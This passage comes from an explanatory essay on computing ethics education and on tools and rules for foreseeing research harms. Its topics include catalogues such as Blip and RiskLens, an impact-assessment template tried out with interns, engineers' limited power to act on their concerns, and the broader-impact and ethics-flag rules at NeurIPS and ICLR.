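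Dougherty found that Harvard's ethics modules from 2017 to 2023 covered every major area of computing except the theory of computation, which studies what computers can and cannot do in principle. Instructors commonly object that theory is too abstract for ethics, much as the academics in the interviews thought their projects were too early to do harm. Dougherty suggests teaching ethics through reductions, the proofs in which students turn one problem into another. A company that uses software to screen applicants also performs a kind of reduction, from hiring to sorting people into categories, and loses information in the process. He proposes that students add a short note to an ordinary reduction exercise, describing a real system that might depend on the reduction and one thing it fails to preserve, which would take no class time.

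### Training that follows a procedure

An engineer who has learned to see values in a design may still not know what to change. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, cite a survey in which practitioners had particular difficulty turning ethical requirements into design measures. The two researchers' training, developed in a European research project, therefore teaches four tasks in a fixed order: identifying the ethical issues in an AI system, matching each issue to a general requirement, choosing practical measures, and looking for tensions between the requirements.

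A session lasts three hours. After a half-hour introduction, groups of up to seven people work on a case for 90 minutes, then compare their answers in a discussion of 45 to 60 minutes. A checklist of questions helps them begin. The requirements come from a list that a European Commission expert group published in 2020 and cover human oversight, safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, well-being and accountability. For the third task, participants pick no more than eight measures from a long catalogue, which forces them to set priorities. Some measures change the technology, and others change the organisation that runs it.

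One exercise for engineers concerns RoboCab, a fictional self-driving taxi. An elderly patient recovering from surgery orders a taxi at a hospital entrance on a rainy evening. RoboCab first chooses a bay around the corner, but when the patient rejects it, the app offers the main entrance. The taxi blocks an ambulance there for two minutes before a remote operator moves it. A group might identify the app's second offer as the issue, since the system already listed the entrance as an emergency zone, and match it to the safety requirement. They could then choose a threshold from the catalogue that alerts the operator as soon as the system detects a risk. They would also face a tension, because always keeping the taxi away from the entrance would leave the ambulance route clear but make a frail passenger walk in the rain.

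Prégent and Grinbaum held eleven pilot sessions with 432 participants between April and October 2026. Participants readily raised ethical questions but struggled to choose measures to address them, so the trainers made matching issues to requirements a separate step. Participants also found it hard to describe tensions until they had chosen some measures, so describing tensions comes last. Beginners tended to take extreme positions, such as that an AI system with any risk of bias should not exist. Project reviewers wanted to adopt dozens of measures at once. Lawyers started with privacy and discrimination, while many engineers started with robustness and safety, and some disagreements lasted to the end.

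Computer scientists sometimes focused on one technical problem and neglected the rest of the case, much like the computational biologist who could at first think only of bioweapons. But these observations are informal, and the trainers did not measure what anyone learned. Almost 300 of the participants were students, and only one session, with 15 people, was for working AI researchers and engineers, whose habits the training would have to change.

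### The generational argument

Supporters of ethics teaching give several reasons to start with students, even though students do not direct research. Foster-Hanson, Oktar and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Measurement of Technology Ethics Education using the REGAIN Empirical Framework*, suggest that students may be easier to influence because their habits are less fixed, and that a course has a whole semester to influence them. In IT Brew's *Why Prof. Amruth Kumar Wants to Make Ethics Unavoidable in Computer Science* (2024), Kumar, a computing professor, says that a company with 200 programmers who all think about ethics is more likely to deal with a problem than one with a single ethics officer who arrives afterwards. He also thinks no graduate should be able to say "This is not my job", which is close to what several company researchers said about their product teams.

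Graduates may also influence the people above them. The best examples in the interviews by Do and colleagues are the accessibility researcher whose student spotted considerations he had missed, and the professor who has "more hope for the new generation". Do and colleagues are hopeful too, and think people may one day be surprised that computer scientists did not routinely consider consequences, though they also want changes to academic incentives.

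Embedded teaching also reaches current professors, so it does not have to wait for them to retire. Grosz and colleagues report that professors who took part learned from the modules, and Kopec says he no longer meets computer science professors who deny that their subject has ethical implications. He gives much of the credit to ChatGPT, so it is hard to know how much the programme contributed.

The weak point in the case for ethics teaching is that a student can raise a concern, but the adviser usually decides what happens to the project. The case becomes much stronger once the students run their own laboratories, and how soon that happens depends on how quickly one generation of researchers replaces another.

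### How much of the teaching practises foresight

The programmes train different steps towards preventing harm. The stakeholder exercises at Harvard and Toronto and the values analysis at Northeastern mainly train students to notice harm. The machine learning module trains them to judge it, since the philosopher describes the harm at the start and the students decide what was wrong with it. The European training covers both steps and also prepares participants to act by having them choose measures.

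Acting on ethical concerns is difficult to practise in a classroom. David Malan, who teaches Harvard's large introductory course, wants students to think ahead because graduates often do not feel able to question a manager's request. Another Harvard module asked students to imagine being software developers deciding whether to redesign a website for disabled users, even if it meant working on their own time. The exercise at least makes students consider giving up their free time, although none of them actually has to.

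These programmes give students less practice in foresight than their aims might suggest. Grosz and colleagues list the ability to "identify and anticipate ethical problems" among the skills they teach, but many lessons begin with a harm that has already happened. In one, the engineers start work only after RoboCab has blocked the ambulance. Foster-Hanson and colleagues point out that courses often rely on such cases, and that judging a known outcome is a different skill from seeing how a decision might lead to it. Only about three of the 21 questions in the designers' version of Prégent and Grinbaum's checklist concern what the system might do in the world, such as whether someone could misuse it. Most of the others concern safeguards and documentation. Prégent and Grinbaum's exercises for reviewers come closer to practising foresight. In one, participants read a proposal for an AI companion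 for families and have to work out for themselves that children might become emotionally dependent on it.

A few teachers have students practise foresight more directly. *Run Wild a Little With Your Imagination* (Klassen and Fiesler, 2022) describes assignments modelled on *Black Mirror*, a television series about technology going wrong, in which students speculate about possible harms. At Princeton, students role-play software development and make ethical decisions with little information. Their instructor also meets some students individually to assess the possible effects of their project proposals, according to Princeton University's *Learning to use computing skills, ethically*.

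In his guide for instructors, Ricks suggests that students answer several questions before they start designing a program. One is "What else could it be used for?" Others concern users the student did not imagine and people whom the tool could help someone to hurt or control. These questions would have suited pix2pix, but to answer them usefully, the Berkeley team would have needed to know something about the demand for fake nudes, which a computing course is unlikely to teach. Ricks recommends bringing in history, psychology and other disciplines. He also recommends asking who failed to expect each past surprise, since people outside a project have sometimes foreseen the problem.

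## The case for giving researchers a method

A researcher who tries to answer Ricks's questions for students still has to decide whom to think about, where to look for examples and when to stop. People who favour a method think this lack of guidance is the main gap. They argue that most researchers already accept that consequences matter, so a procedure that fits into a current project would help more than another lesson in why they matter. They have in mind researchers like the assistant professor who asked Do and colleagues for a guideline.

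A method can also help sooner than teaching. Professors can use a form or a website as easily as students can, so there is no need to wait for a new generation of researchers. Deng and colleagues supported larger institutional changes but expected them to be slow and costly, so they set out to build something researchers could adopt immediately.

Many methods already exist, which complicates the case for giving researchers one. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), a study of how to engage developers who think responsible AI has nothing to do with them, describes a large number of templates and frameworks. Yet the academics Do and colleagues interviewed reported using none. Supporters answer that most of these tools suit product teams better than researchers. Microsoft, for example, requires its product teams to complete an impact assessment before they launch any AI-based feature.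 A few groups have therefore built tools for researchers, and others have tested whether a structured method of any kind improves what people come up with.

### Cards, stories and rings of consequences

The simplest methods are prompts for conversation. Teams can work through a set of cards, such as the Envisioning Cards or the Tarot Cards of Tech. In a card game called Judgment Call, players imagine reviews of a product, such as a one-star review from a user who feels that it invaded her privacy. In design fiction, people invent objects or events from a possible future to examine their effects. In Timelines, a design fiction activity for technology developers, participants make up stories from news headlines.

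The Futures Wheel is more systematic. A team writes a trend in the middle of a page, asks what would happen next, and writes the consequences that everyone finds plausible in a ring around it. It then adds the consequences of those in a second ring, and the consequences of the second ring in a third. If the trend is that companion chatbots become common, the first ring might include lonely people talking to them every evening. The second might include fewer people joining clubs, and the third might include clubs closing, which would also affect people who never used a chatbot. In Empathy Mapping, the team instead picks one person the technology affects and writes down what that person sees, hears, says, does, thinks and feels.

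Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) compared these two methods with free brainstorming in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*. In six workshops on a companion chatbot, the teams with a structured method did clearly better, and the researchers dropped free brainstorming from the rest of the study. This directly supports the claim that a procedure helps, but only two of the six teams brainstormed freely, so one unusually quick or slow team could have changed the result.

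Cards and wheels also depend on what their users already know. Pang, Santy and colleagues (2024) point out in *BLIP* that results vary with the make-up of the team, and that novices may lack the knowledge to answer the prompts. Good prompts don't supply that missing knowledge, which Merton called ignorance.

### A catalogue of past trouble

Some of the academics whom Do and colleagues interviewed asked for a collection of past mistakes. Pang, who worked on those interviews, then built one, a website called Blip, with others at the University of Washington.

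The software collects articles from the technology magazines MIT Technology Review, TechCrunch, The Verge and WIRED. A classifier trained on 1,500 hand-labelled headlines removes articles whose titles suggest product launches or company news. A language model then checks whether each remaining article discusses an undesirable consequence for society. If so, the model writes a short summary of the consequence and files it under one of ten areas of life, such as health, politics or the economy. Users can browse the summaries as cards, filter them by technology or area, and open the original articles. A search for articles about social media, voice assistants and virtual reality found 42,405, of which 2,616 passed both filters.

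The process makes mistakes. Pang and colleagues checked 50 summaries and found 42 accurate. The model and the team chose the same area of life for only 38% of a test set, partly because the areas overlap. Such errors do less harm in a tool for prompting ideas than in a reference work, since users can open the source with one click.

In the first trial, nine computer scientists who had published on one of the three technologies listed its undesirable consequences from memory. They then searched online for more, and finally used Blip. On average they remembered 6.11, found another 3.88 by searching and added 7.00 with Blip. Their lists also became more varied. One participant with more than five papers on social media and mental health listed only health-related harms before using Blip, then added consequences for privacy, the economy and freedom of speech.

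Participants used Blip last, so it was credited only with consequences they had neither remembered nor already found, which makes the seven more impressive. But listing a harm that is already on a card is easier than foreseeing one. The trial shows that people learn about their field quickly from a catalogue, and that even specialists know less about their field's harms than one might expect. It was not designed to show whether they would spot a harm that nobody had yet reported.

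In the second trial, which was closer to real use, six doctoral students looked for consequences relevant to their current projects. They bookmarked an average of 7.67 articles in about 13 minutes. One student was working on a vision-language model, which handles images and text together, with a component that adapted to each user's preferences. The student had not thought this component could have any consequences until reading in an article that over-personalised voice assistants might make people less creative. The article was about a different technology, so the student had to work out the connection.

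All six thought Blip would be useful to others in their area. Four thought it useful for their own project, and three said they would use it for future ones. A student in robotics found the consequences too socio-economic and did not feel qualified to address them. Another, who was building a heart monitor, was unsure whether thinking about consequences was part of the job. These students had a method, so lacking one cannot have been their only obstacle.

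### Letting a language model suggest the harms

A catalogue contains only harms that people have reported, but a language model can propose harms for a project that does not exist yet. In a tool called AHA!, the user describes a setting where an AI system might operate, and a language model writes examples of how the system's failures could hurt particular people. ExploreGen generates possible uses of a technology and sorts them by the risk levels in the European Union's AI Act.

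*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that brings this help into the program where people build applications on language models. A developer writing instructions for an English-to-French translator sees a warning symbol and can click it to bring up related news articles and possible uses and harms. The developer can then open a diagram of uses, stakeholders and harms to edit and extend. The tool's main attraction is that it raises ethics while people are busy designing, which is when Harvard's teachers had found that students forgot it.

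Tools like these mostly serve one person at a time, so Govers and colleagues tested AI help for whole teams. They ran ten workshops with 54 people, mostly professionals, researchers and students. Some teams had an AI assistant that could offer hints, refine and group ideas, and point to real incidents, while others worked without it. Six teams assessed a companion chatbot and four assessed a system for allocating donated kidneys. Five people from a pool of 90 then scored each idea. The researchers recruited the pool online, and everyone in it worked in law or AI engineering and used AI regularly.

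For the chatbot, teams with AI help produced 242 ideas and the others 163. The assisted teams listed 68 benefits instead of 29, but only 96 risks instead of 80. Raters found their risks somewhat more plausible and more severe, though no more original. For the kidney system, the assisted teams listed 46 risks and the others 42, with similar scores for plausibility and severity, so the AI helped least where specialist knowledge mattered most. Govers and colleagues noticed that the risks people thought of themselves tended to be more systemic and longer-term, while the AI mostly suggested faults in the model.

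After the chatbot workshops, people who had used the AI felt less anxious, more confident and more comfortable recommending the chatbot to a friend. They may have been right to relax, since they also had more responses to the risks, but they were supposed to be examining the chatbot critically. One participant said that under time pressure the team became "less critical of what the tool said", which is worrying because researchers near a deadline face the same pressure.

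RiskLens (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026), a newer system, combines a catalogue of past incidents with a language model to find the incidents most similar to a proposed AI product. The language model labels every product and incident on eight features, including the type of technology, the field of use, the scale and the intended users. An incident gains points for each feature it shares with the product, with type of technology counting most, and more if their descriptions are similar. The user sees the five best matches out of 2,034 incidents, each with an invented scenario for the new product, ratings of likelihood, harmfulness and urgency, and suggested safeguards.

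RiskLens can match a product with an incident from a different field. It matched a digital wallet that stores receipts with an incident in which users of a chatbot service could see other people's private conversations. It matched an email marketing tool with a case in which researchers had used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. A simpler search that only compared descriptions returned a case in which Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous physical challenge.

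A language model compared the recommendations of the two systems and preferred those of RiskLens 86% of the time. But Tang and colleagues had trained RiskLens on relevance scores from the same model, so the comparison was not fully independent. As a check, one of the researchers judged 50 pairs and agreed with the model on 86% of them.

The 21 people who tried RiskLens drew up a plan for assessing a product's risks, used the system, then revised the plan. They rated the revised plan higher on all 11 measures. The study had no control group, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge, and people would probably prefer their second attempt after an hour of thinking about the subject, with or without a tool.

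### A template for research projects

Companies and governments have produced forms for assessing AI systems, but these had seen little testing before the classroom study *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023). In the study, each team completed one of three prominent forms for an imaginary video chatbot. The study concluded that the forms could help people imagine harms and reduce them. Such forms are designed for systems with a definite purpose, so Deng and colleagues wrote one for research.

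They developed it with the 25 company researchers they interviewed and 16 experts, most of whom had written or reviewed impact assessments or worked on responsible computing. The researchers each tried a draft on one of their own published papers. Many jumped back and forth between the people affected and the ways a result could hurt them, so the seventh and final version leaves those parts unnumbered. Others wanted to know what to do about a harm they had found, and an expert who reviews assessments said researchers often admit to harms without proposing solutions.

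The resulting Societal Impact Assessment template has 16 questions in four sections. An introductory video explains that the form does not cover risks to study participants, which most of the interviewed researchers had confused with downstream harm.

The face-swapping software whose junior researcher worried about misuse but said nothing can illustrate the steps, though the answers here are invented. The researcher first describes the project in language that a lawyer or product manager could follow, and lists what the team will release and to whom. The team might release a public paper and an online demonstration but keep the trained model inside the company. Listing the paper and the demonstration separately matters because a paper explains the technique to specialists, while anybody can use a demonstration.

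The team then considers the intended uses, especially any in the company's own products. For example, it might expect film studios to put an actor's face on a stunt performer, and the company to add a feature to its photo app.

The template's list of those affected covers individuals, marginalised groups, companies, industries, governments and civil society, with a reminder to include those affected indirectly. App users are easy to think of, but the reminder should also lead the team to consider the person whose face somebody else uploads and the stranger whose body appears below it. The team might think of banks that check identity from photographs, since the list includes companies.

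The researcher then describes the best outcome for each group. Studios would save money, and a witness in a documentary could speak with their face replaced by another. It is hard to think of any benefit for people whose pictures strangers upload, so that group is a good place to look for harm.

The part on harms starts with the limitations of the research. For example, if the training photographs show mostly light-skinned people, the model may lighten a darker face. The researcher then considers three ways harm could arise. The first is accidental misuse, as when a teenager posts a swapped picture as a joke and others believe it. The second is deliberate abuse, such as putting a classmate's face on a sexual image. The third is intended use, since studios might reuse actors' faces without paying them even if everything works as planned.

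Finally, the researcher weighs each harm by its likelihood, its size, how heavily it falls on one group and how soon it would occur. Sexual images of real people would rank high on all four. The research team could make the demonstration reject nude pictures and mark every output as altered. Only the product team could set an age limit for the photo app, so the researcher would write down how to persuade that team to set one.

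If the whole team has to fill in the form's section on how the work could be abused, a junior researcher can raise the subject without seeming negative to the manager. The team must still decide for itself whether to publish.

### The trial with interns

Over a week, fifteen research interns at one large American technology company, mostly doctoral students, applied the template to their current projects. They took 81 minutes on average, and 11 of them returned to the template at least once. Eighty-one minutes is about a quarter of one per cent of the working time in a three-month project at 40 hours a week.

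Most interns rated the template well for helping them identify the people affected and the possible harms. One had assumed the project could do no harm because it was "merely assistive tech for blind people", but found unintended consequences while filling in the template and planned to change the design. Twelve of the 15 said the template had convinced them, or further convinced them, that they should address the negative effects of their research. It was less helpful for preparing responses to the harms.

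All 15 would recommend the template to other computing researchers, but only seven agreed they would use it again. The doctoral students who tried Blip had also found it more useful for others than for themselves. An intern explained that the form was too long to fill in voluntarily alongside other work, but would be worth doing if the team were going to discuss it in a meeting. The form took less than an hour and a half, so the objection seems to be less about the time than about doing work that nobody had asked for.

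Another answer is more damaging to the view that researchers lack a method. Seven interns disagreed that the template had helped them overcome practical obstacles to considering harm. In exit interviews, Deng and colleagues learned that these interns had not seen any such obstacles. Apparently they had never tried to consider harm, or had never felt they needed a procedure for it. Full-time researchers might have answered differently, but many were reluctant to participate because of the time it would take or because they did not want to reveal unpublished work.

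The form also suited some fields better than others. An intern working on the theory of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error, finished in 25 minutes with 147 words and thought most of the questions about impact did not apply. An intern in AI and healthcare wrote 1,312 words. The theorist may have been right that only a few specialists could use the results, but the academics in the earlier interviews had also thought their work too preliminary to do harm. Nothing on the form showed whether an answer of "not applicable" was correct or careless.

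### Longer lists and better decisions

Most of these methods aim to make people think of more consequences. Psychologists working with Michael Mumford at the University of Oklahoma studied whether that leads to better decisions.

For *Consequences Identification in Forecasting and Ethical Decision-making*, Stenmark, Antes and colleagues (2011) asked 104 psychology undergraduates to play the manager of an electronics company. The students received eight emails, each raising an ethical problem. For each, they described what they could do, predicted the consequences, then made a decision and explained it. Trained judges scored the predictions and the ethics of the decisions. Students who identified the consequences that mattered most in the situation made better forecasts and more ethical decisions. Those who listed more consequences made better forecasts, but their decisions were no more ethical.

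In *Forecasting and ethical decision-making*, Stenmark (2013) repeated the exercise with 76 students and four emails. Students who were better at identifying critical consequences again tended to make better forecasts and more ethical decisions, as did those who thought about consequences for other people. This time, students who listed more consequences tended to make less ethical decisions. The analysis controlled for how well each student had identified the critical consequences, so the extra items were probably padding. In an earlier study by the group, identifying the critical causes of a problem was also associated with better forecasts and decisions, but identifying more causes was not.

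If the pattern holds for researchers, it counts against judging a tool by how many harms people list with it, which was the measure in the first trial of Blip. It also supports the last part of the template, where the researcher decides which harms are most serious, and suggests that an assistant producing dozens of plausible risks could even get in the way.

The findings are limited, however. The studies did not compare students who had learned to look for critical consequences with students who had not, so more thoughtful students may simply have done better at everything. The same judges scored the consequences, the forecasts and the decisions, which tends to make the scores agree. One of their criteria for an ethical decision was concern for other people's welfare, so a link between ethical decisions and thinking about other people is to be expected. The participants were undergraduates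 responding to imaginary emails, so they had nothing to lose by choosing well.

That last point also limits an otherwise encouraging result. The researchers expected pressure to make decisions worse, and it did not. But the pressure in the 2013 study came from participants' belief that better answers would improve their chance of winning $50, and a doctoral student with a paper due faces more pressure than that. Fichtel, Gujar and colleagues add in *Looking around and looking ahead* that few studies had considered how forecasting interacts with features of the problem, such as the size of the consequences and how far people agree about what is right.

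### Harms that are not on any list

Critics say that catalogues prepare researchers for past harms rather than new ones. Blip can include a harm only after a journalist or researcher has written about it. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that its sources are mostly American, in English and written for readers who like technology, so harm to people outside that readership may never appear. A researcher who finds nothing relevant in the catalogue could also take that as reassurance.

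Supporters can reply that a new technology often causes a familiar kind of harm. The digital wallet and the chatbot service had little in common except that both stored private information, but that was enough to make one a warning for the other. Catalogues can also be updated as fields change, and both Blip and RiskLens regularly add new material. Such updates are needed because fields change quickly. Autonomous agents, AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves, made up 1% of the new products in RiskLens's collection up to October 2024 and 18% of those added between then and June 2026.

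Tang and colleagues tested whether RiskLens could handle this change. They trained it only on material from before November 2024 and tried it on 150 later products. The language model still chose its recommendations over those of a simpler search 85% of the time. This shows the rule for matching products to incidents did not go out of date, but Tang and colleagues did not check whether the recommended incidents resembled any harm the later products caused.

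Open questions avoid the problem in principle, because the template includes deliberate abuse whether or not anyone has abused that kind of software before. In practice, people answer with what they know. One of Deng and colleagues' experts had seen researchers "stay in their comfort zone" and repeat commonplaces when they considered later harms. The face-swapping example is easy to complete now because fake images have already harmed so many people. It would probably have been harder for Isola and colleagues in 2016, before DeepNude.

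### Usefulness and accuracy

None of these trials compared the harms that people listed with what later happened. They measured how many consequences people named, how plausible raters found them, or how useful people thought the tool was. Ratings of usefulness can mislead, because participants know that the researcher hopes the tool will work, and people can enjoy using a method that misses the most serious harm. In the psychologists' studies, "forecast quality" meant detail, complexity and attention to the critical parts of the problem, and the forecasts couldn't be checked against real events because the company was imaginary. Deng and colleagues chose not to analyse what the interns wrote, to protect their unpublished work, so it is unknown whether the 1,312 words described more serious harms than the 147.

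Supporters reply in part that accuracy is the wrong standard, because foresight concerns what is plausible, and a successful warning may prevent the harm it describes. This is fair, but they still need some other way to judge a list of possible harms, since a method that listed every conceivable harm would be useless. Rating harms for plausibility and severity is a start, though raters share the blind spots of their time.

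A harder test would give people a catalogue frozen at a past date, ask them to assess a project from that year, and compare their predictions with the project's later history. Hindsight makes this difficult, because most computer scientists now know about fake nudes, and recent language models have been trained on text about them. Researchers could avoid this problem by choosing obscure projects, or by storing today's assessments and checking them in five years.

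### Filling in the form

Even a good method can become a paperwork exercise. Several of the experts Deng and colleagues consulted wanted to collect model answers for beginners, but two warned that people would copy the answers without thinking about their own research. Deng and colleagues also cite scholars who fear "performative accountability", in which a company completes assessments to look responsible without changing what it does. Researchers may also describe harms without hearing from anyone who would suffer them.

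Deng and colleagues accept much of this. They describe the template as an initial step, and think outside experts should evaluate a company's assessments and affected communities should be able to contest them. They also recommend presenting the form as a way to improve the research. There is some evidence that it does, since many of the interns said it had made their work more rigorous or suggested new directions.

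An expert whose organisation already used such assessments offered the most practical remedy. After researchers there learned that their manager would read their assessments and some senior executives would see them, the expert saw "a drastic improvement in the quality of the assessments". The expert attributed the improvement to the new readers and did not mention any change to the form.

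## The case for changing incentives and rules

People who favour new incentives and rules think that researchers could foresee more than they do, but that nobody rewards them for trying. They also think that researchers who see a harm coming often lack the authority to prevent it. They would therefore expect impact assessments to improve once managers read them.

A researcher who spends a week thinking about misuse gives up a week of their own research, in a field where many already complain of pressure to publish quickly. The benefit goes to strangers who will never hear about it, and a less careful laboratory may publish first. If a funder or a conference demands the same work from everyone, nobody falls behind by doing it. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) add in *ESR* that voluntary tools reach only the people who choose to use them, so they built a compulsory review at Stanford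 University.

### Engineers who saw the problem

Lack of authority is easiest to see among people who have already noticed a harm. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software engineers in 2022 and interviewed 21 of them. They asked whether the engineers had ever had ethical concerns about software they worked on, and let them decide what counted as ethical. Seventeen described concerns about military uses, 14 about privacy, 13 about advertising and 11 about surveillance. The engineers had been coding for an average of 17 years, and several had thought well beyond their own task. One, who worked on face recognition, could not think of a use for it without ethical problems.

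How much the engineers could do about a concern depended largely on how much of the business it threatened. One engineer reported an error in safety software for construction cranes and got an immediate investigation, because recent accidents had made everybody nervous. On another project, the same engineer objected to rounding down the map coordinates of houses, which would have wrongly denied some owners flood insurance. He suggested that the program answer "maybe" for houses near a boundary so that somebody could check them. The client said she did not care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit. An engineer at a payday lender saw no point in raising his concern, since he objected to the company's whole business.

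Some engineers succeeded by making a different argument. The engineer working on face recognition thought that checking whether two pictures show the same person was less dangerous than identifying strangers. He persuaded his managers to make the switch by pointing out that the team was too small for the harder project of identifying strangers. This approach works only when the safer choice also takes fewer resources.

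Quitting had mixed results. One client cancelled a project after a contractor resigned, but another company hired a replacement. Alberto excused making DeepNude on the grounds that someone else would probably have made it, but some of these engineers really were replaceable, so refusing would have achieved little. Many were not in a position to refuse. One engineer found it easier to leave because he had inherited life insurance money, while another explained that Indian engineers on American work visas may have to find a new job quickly or leave the country.

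Widder and colleagues conclude that engineers need not only help spotting ethical problems but also the power, probably collective, to resolve them. Only one interviewee mentioned trying to organise a union, and he was doing it alone.

Widder and colleagues looked for people with concerns, so their study cannot show how common such concerns are. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a survey of 421 developers, more than half of whom had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. But people can regret an effect they never foresaw. The argument about power fits the junior researcher who kept quiet about face-swapping software better than it fits a professor who chooses her own projects and can drop one without asking a manager. Lack of authority therefore does not explain why the professors interviewed by Do and colleagues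 had no routine for considering consequences.

### Somebody else's part of the system

Even engineers with authority over their own work may consider the harm outside their responsibility. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. Most AI products combine ready-made parts that pass from one developer to another. The engineers often felt that the questions in responsible AI guidelines were not theirs to answer, or that they had no means of answering them, and some thought the job belonged to the person before or after them in the supply chain. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder compares this with Nike, which at first denied responsibility for conditions in the factories that made its shoes because a subcontractor ran them.

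The engineers have a point, because people in a supply chain often do not know enough to judge the whole system. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives several reasons why a firm that uses an AI system may be unaware of its risks. Suppliers may withhold what they know, probably for commercial reasons, or may not realise they have created a risk. Some risks appear only when somebody combines the parts. Researchers at the other end of the chain face similar obstacles, as the pix2pix team did. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each participant can plausibly blame another.

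Widder and Nafus criticise ethics checklists because they think the checklists assume that one person can see and control an entire system. They want engineers to take responsibility instead for their dealings with the people around them in the supply chain. A team that supplies a model might, for example, tell its users what is wrong with the training data and ask what they plan to build. This would have helped the company researchers who never learned that a product team had adopted their work. It would have helped the Berkeley team less, since anyone could download pix2pix without speaking to them.

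### A change to peer review

If individual researchers have little reason to ask about harm and can easily leave that to others, someone has to put the question to all of them. In 2018 Brent Hecht and eleven other computer scientists proposed doing this through peer review, the assessment by other researchers that almost every computer scientist must go through to publish. According to Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, the proposal's aims included making the effects of research more visible and encouraging work on reducing the harmful ones.

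In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the leading machine learning conferences, required every paper to include a broader impact statement covering both good and bad effects on society. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and researchers whose work was very theoretical could write that it did not apply to them.

The organisers were less clear about what would happen to a poor statement. They told authors that they would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but warned in the call for papers that they could reject work on ethical grounds. Reviewers could also flag a paper for separate ethical assessment. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, report that the organisers sent 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers. The organisers rejected four and accepted seven on condition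 that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data. Nearly all other authors could meet the requirement with a single sentence.

### What the authors wrote

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine et al., 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They averaged 169 words. In 185 papers, about 10%, the authors effectively declined to write one, sometimes putting only "Not applicable". This happened in a quarter of the theory papers but only 1% of those on the social aspects of machine learning.

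The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a language model. It covered misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on those questions. OpenAI may well have written it without the requirement, but it shows how much a team can write when it gives people time for the task.

Authors also wrote more about benefits than harms. Ashurst and colleagues counted an average of 4.6 synonyms for "positive" and 3.6 for "negative" per statement. They call the measure crude because it misses implied benefits, such as when an author mentions a use in healthcare without calling it good. Nanayakkara and colleagues closely read 300 of the statements, chosen at random, and found that some authors mentioned no harms. One team wrote that "no one is put at disadvantage from this research".

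Efficiency was the most common subject in the sample. It came up in 30% of statements, often as a technical merit with no mention of whom it would help. Bias or fairness appeared in 24% and privacy in 19%. Only 6% discussed effects on the media, such as fake images, and about the same share discussed effects on jobs. Almost two-thirds mentioned someone the work might affect, but only 24% indicated who should address a problem.

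Some statements show the kind of foresight that the pix2pix paper lacked. One team working on image generation wrote that making content easier to create would also make it easier to misuse, for example in harmful deepfakes. DeepNude had already been in the news, so the team was recognising a known harm in its own work, which readers would still want it to do. Other teams wrote sentences that would fit hundreds of papers. One described the benefits of its method, then added that any method of its type might have military uses and "Our work is no exception". Another argued, much as Alberto had about Photoshop, that its method only improved on what was already possible and so was unlikely to help anyone misuse the technology.

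A survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers to NeurIPS, helps to explain the quality of the statements. The great majority had spent less than two hours on the statement, and almost half had spent less than one. Many saw it as a burden, and only 16% had asked anyone outside the team for help. Lack of time cannot be the whole explanation, because the interns in the trial by Deng and colleagues spent about as little time on a template that most of them found useful. The interns had a list of questions to work through, whereas NeurIPS gave authors very little official guidance.

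The timing was also poor. Nanayakkara and colleagues concluded that most authors wrote the statement at the end of a project, partly because the conference announced the rule when much of the work was well advanced. An author who discovers a serious problem at that point can describe it but would have to start again to change the design.

### Checklists and ethics flags

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement in 2021. The new organisers explained that authors wanted more guidance and more freedom in how they discussed the subject. Authors now filled in a checklist on responsible research, which included the question "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" This was an improvement in one respect, because authors could not answer it by listing benefits. But the discussion now counted towards the page limit. The organisers allowed one more page, which authors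 could use for anything, so they had to choose between discussing harm and describing another experiment.

The three leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, now use various combinations of ethics statements, checklists and ethics flags. Reviewers may flag a paper for how the authors collected their data, for instance, or for the authors' failure to anticipate misuse.

Liu and others examined the ethics discussions at NeurIPS 2021, but a study of a single year cannot show whether criticism changes what researchers do next. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) studied this question at ICLR because it publishes every submission and review, including those of rejected papers. Flagged submissions rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026, though the conference also grew a great deal. The researchers found 446 flagged papers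 that were rejected or withdrawn from ICLR and later released elsewhere. By then the original reviewers had no more influence, so any lasting change would suggest that the authors had taken the criticism seriously.

| What the authors did about the flagged concern | Papers |
|---|---|
| Nothing visible | 217 |
| Mainly changed the wording | 153 |
| Changed the methods, the procedures or both | 76 |

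Only 17% had changed the research itself, for example by removing details that identified people or by adding a safety evaluation. Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. The authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them after rejection. Usually only one reviewer out of three to five had raised the ethical concern, so authors had reason to hope the next reviewers would not mention it. One author they interviewed likened peer review to a "coin flip".

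These findings support the view that incentives matter, because authors made concessions while doing so could help them and stopped when it couldn't. They support the rule less strongly. The 17% figure may understate the rule's effect, since it leaves out authors who gave up a project because of a flag, but it may also overstate it, since some authors probably had other reasons for their changes. Flags also cover much more than downstream harm. Of the 25 papers, which the researchers had picked for variety, only four had been flagged over harmful applications.

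Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit a paper, so that the concern is not lost after a rejection. They also suggest a short ethics submission before the full paper, while authors can still change their plans.

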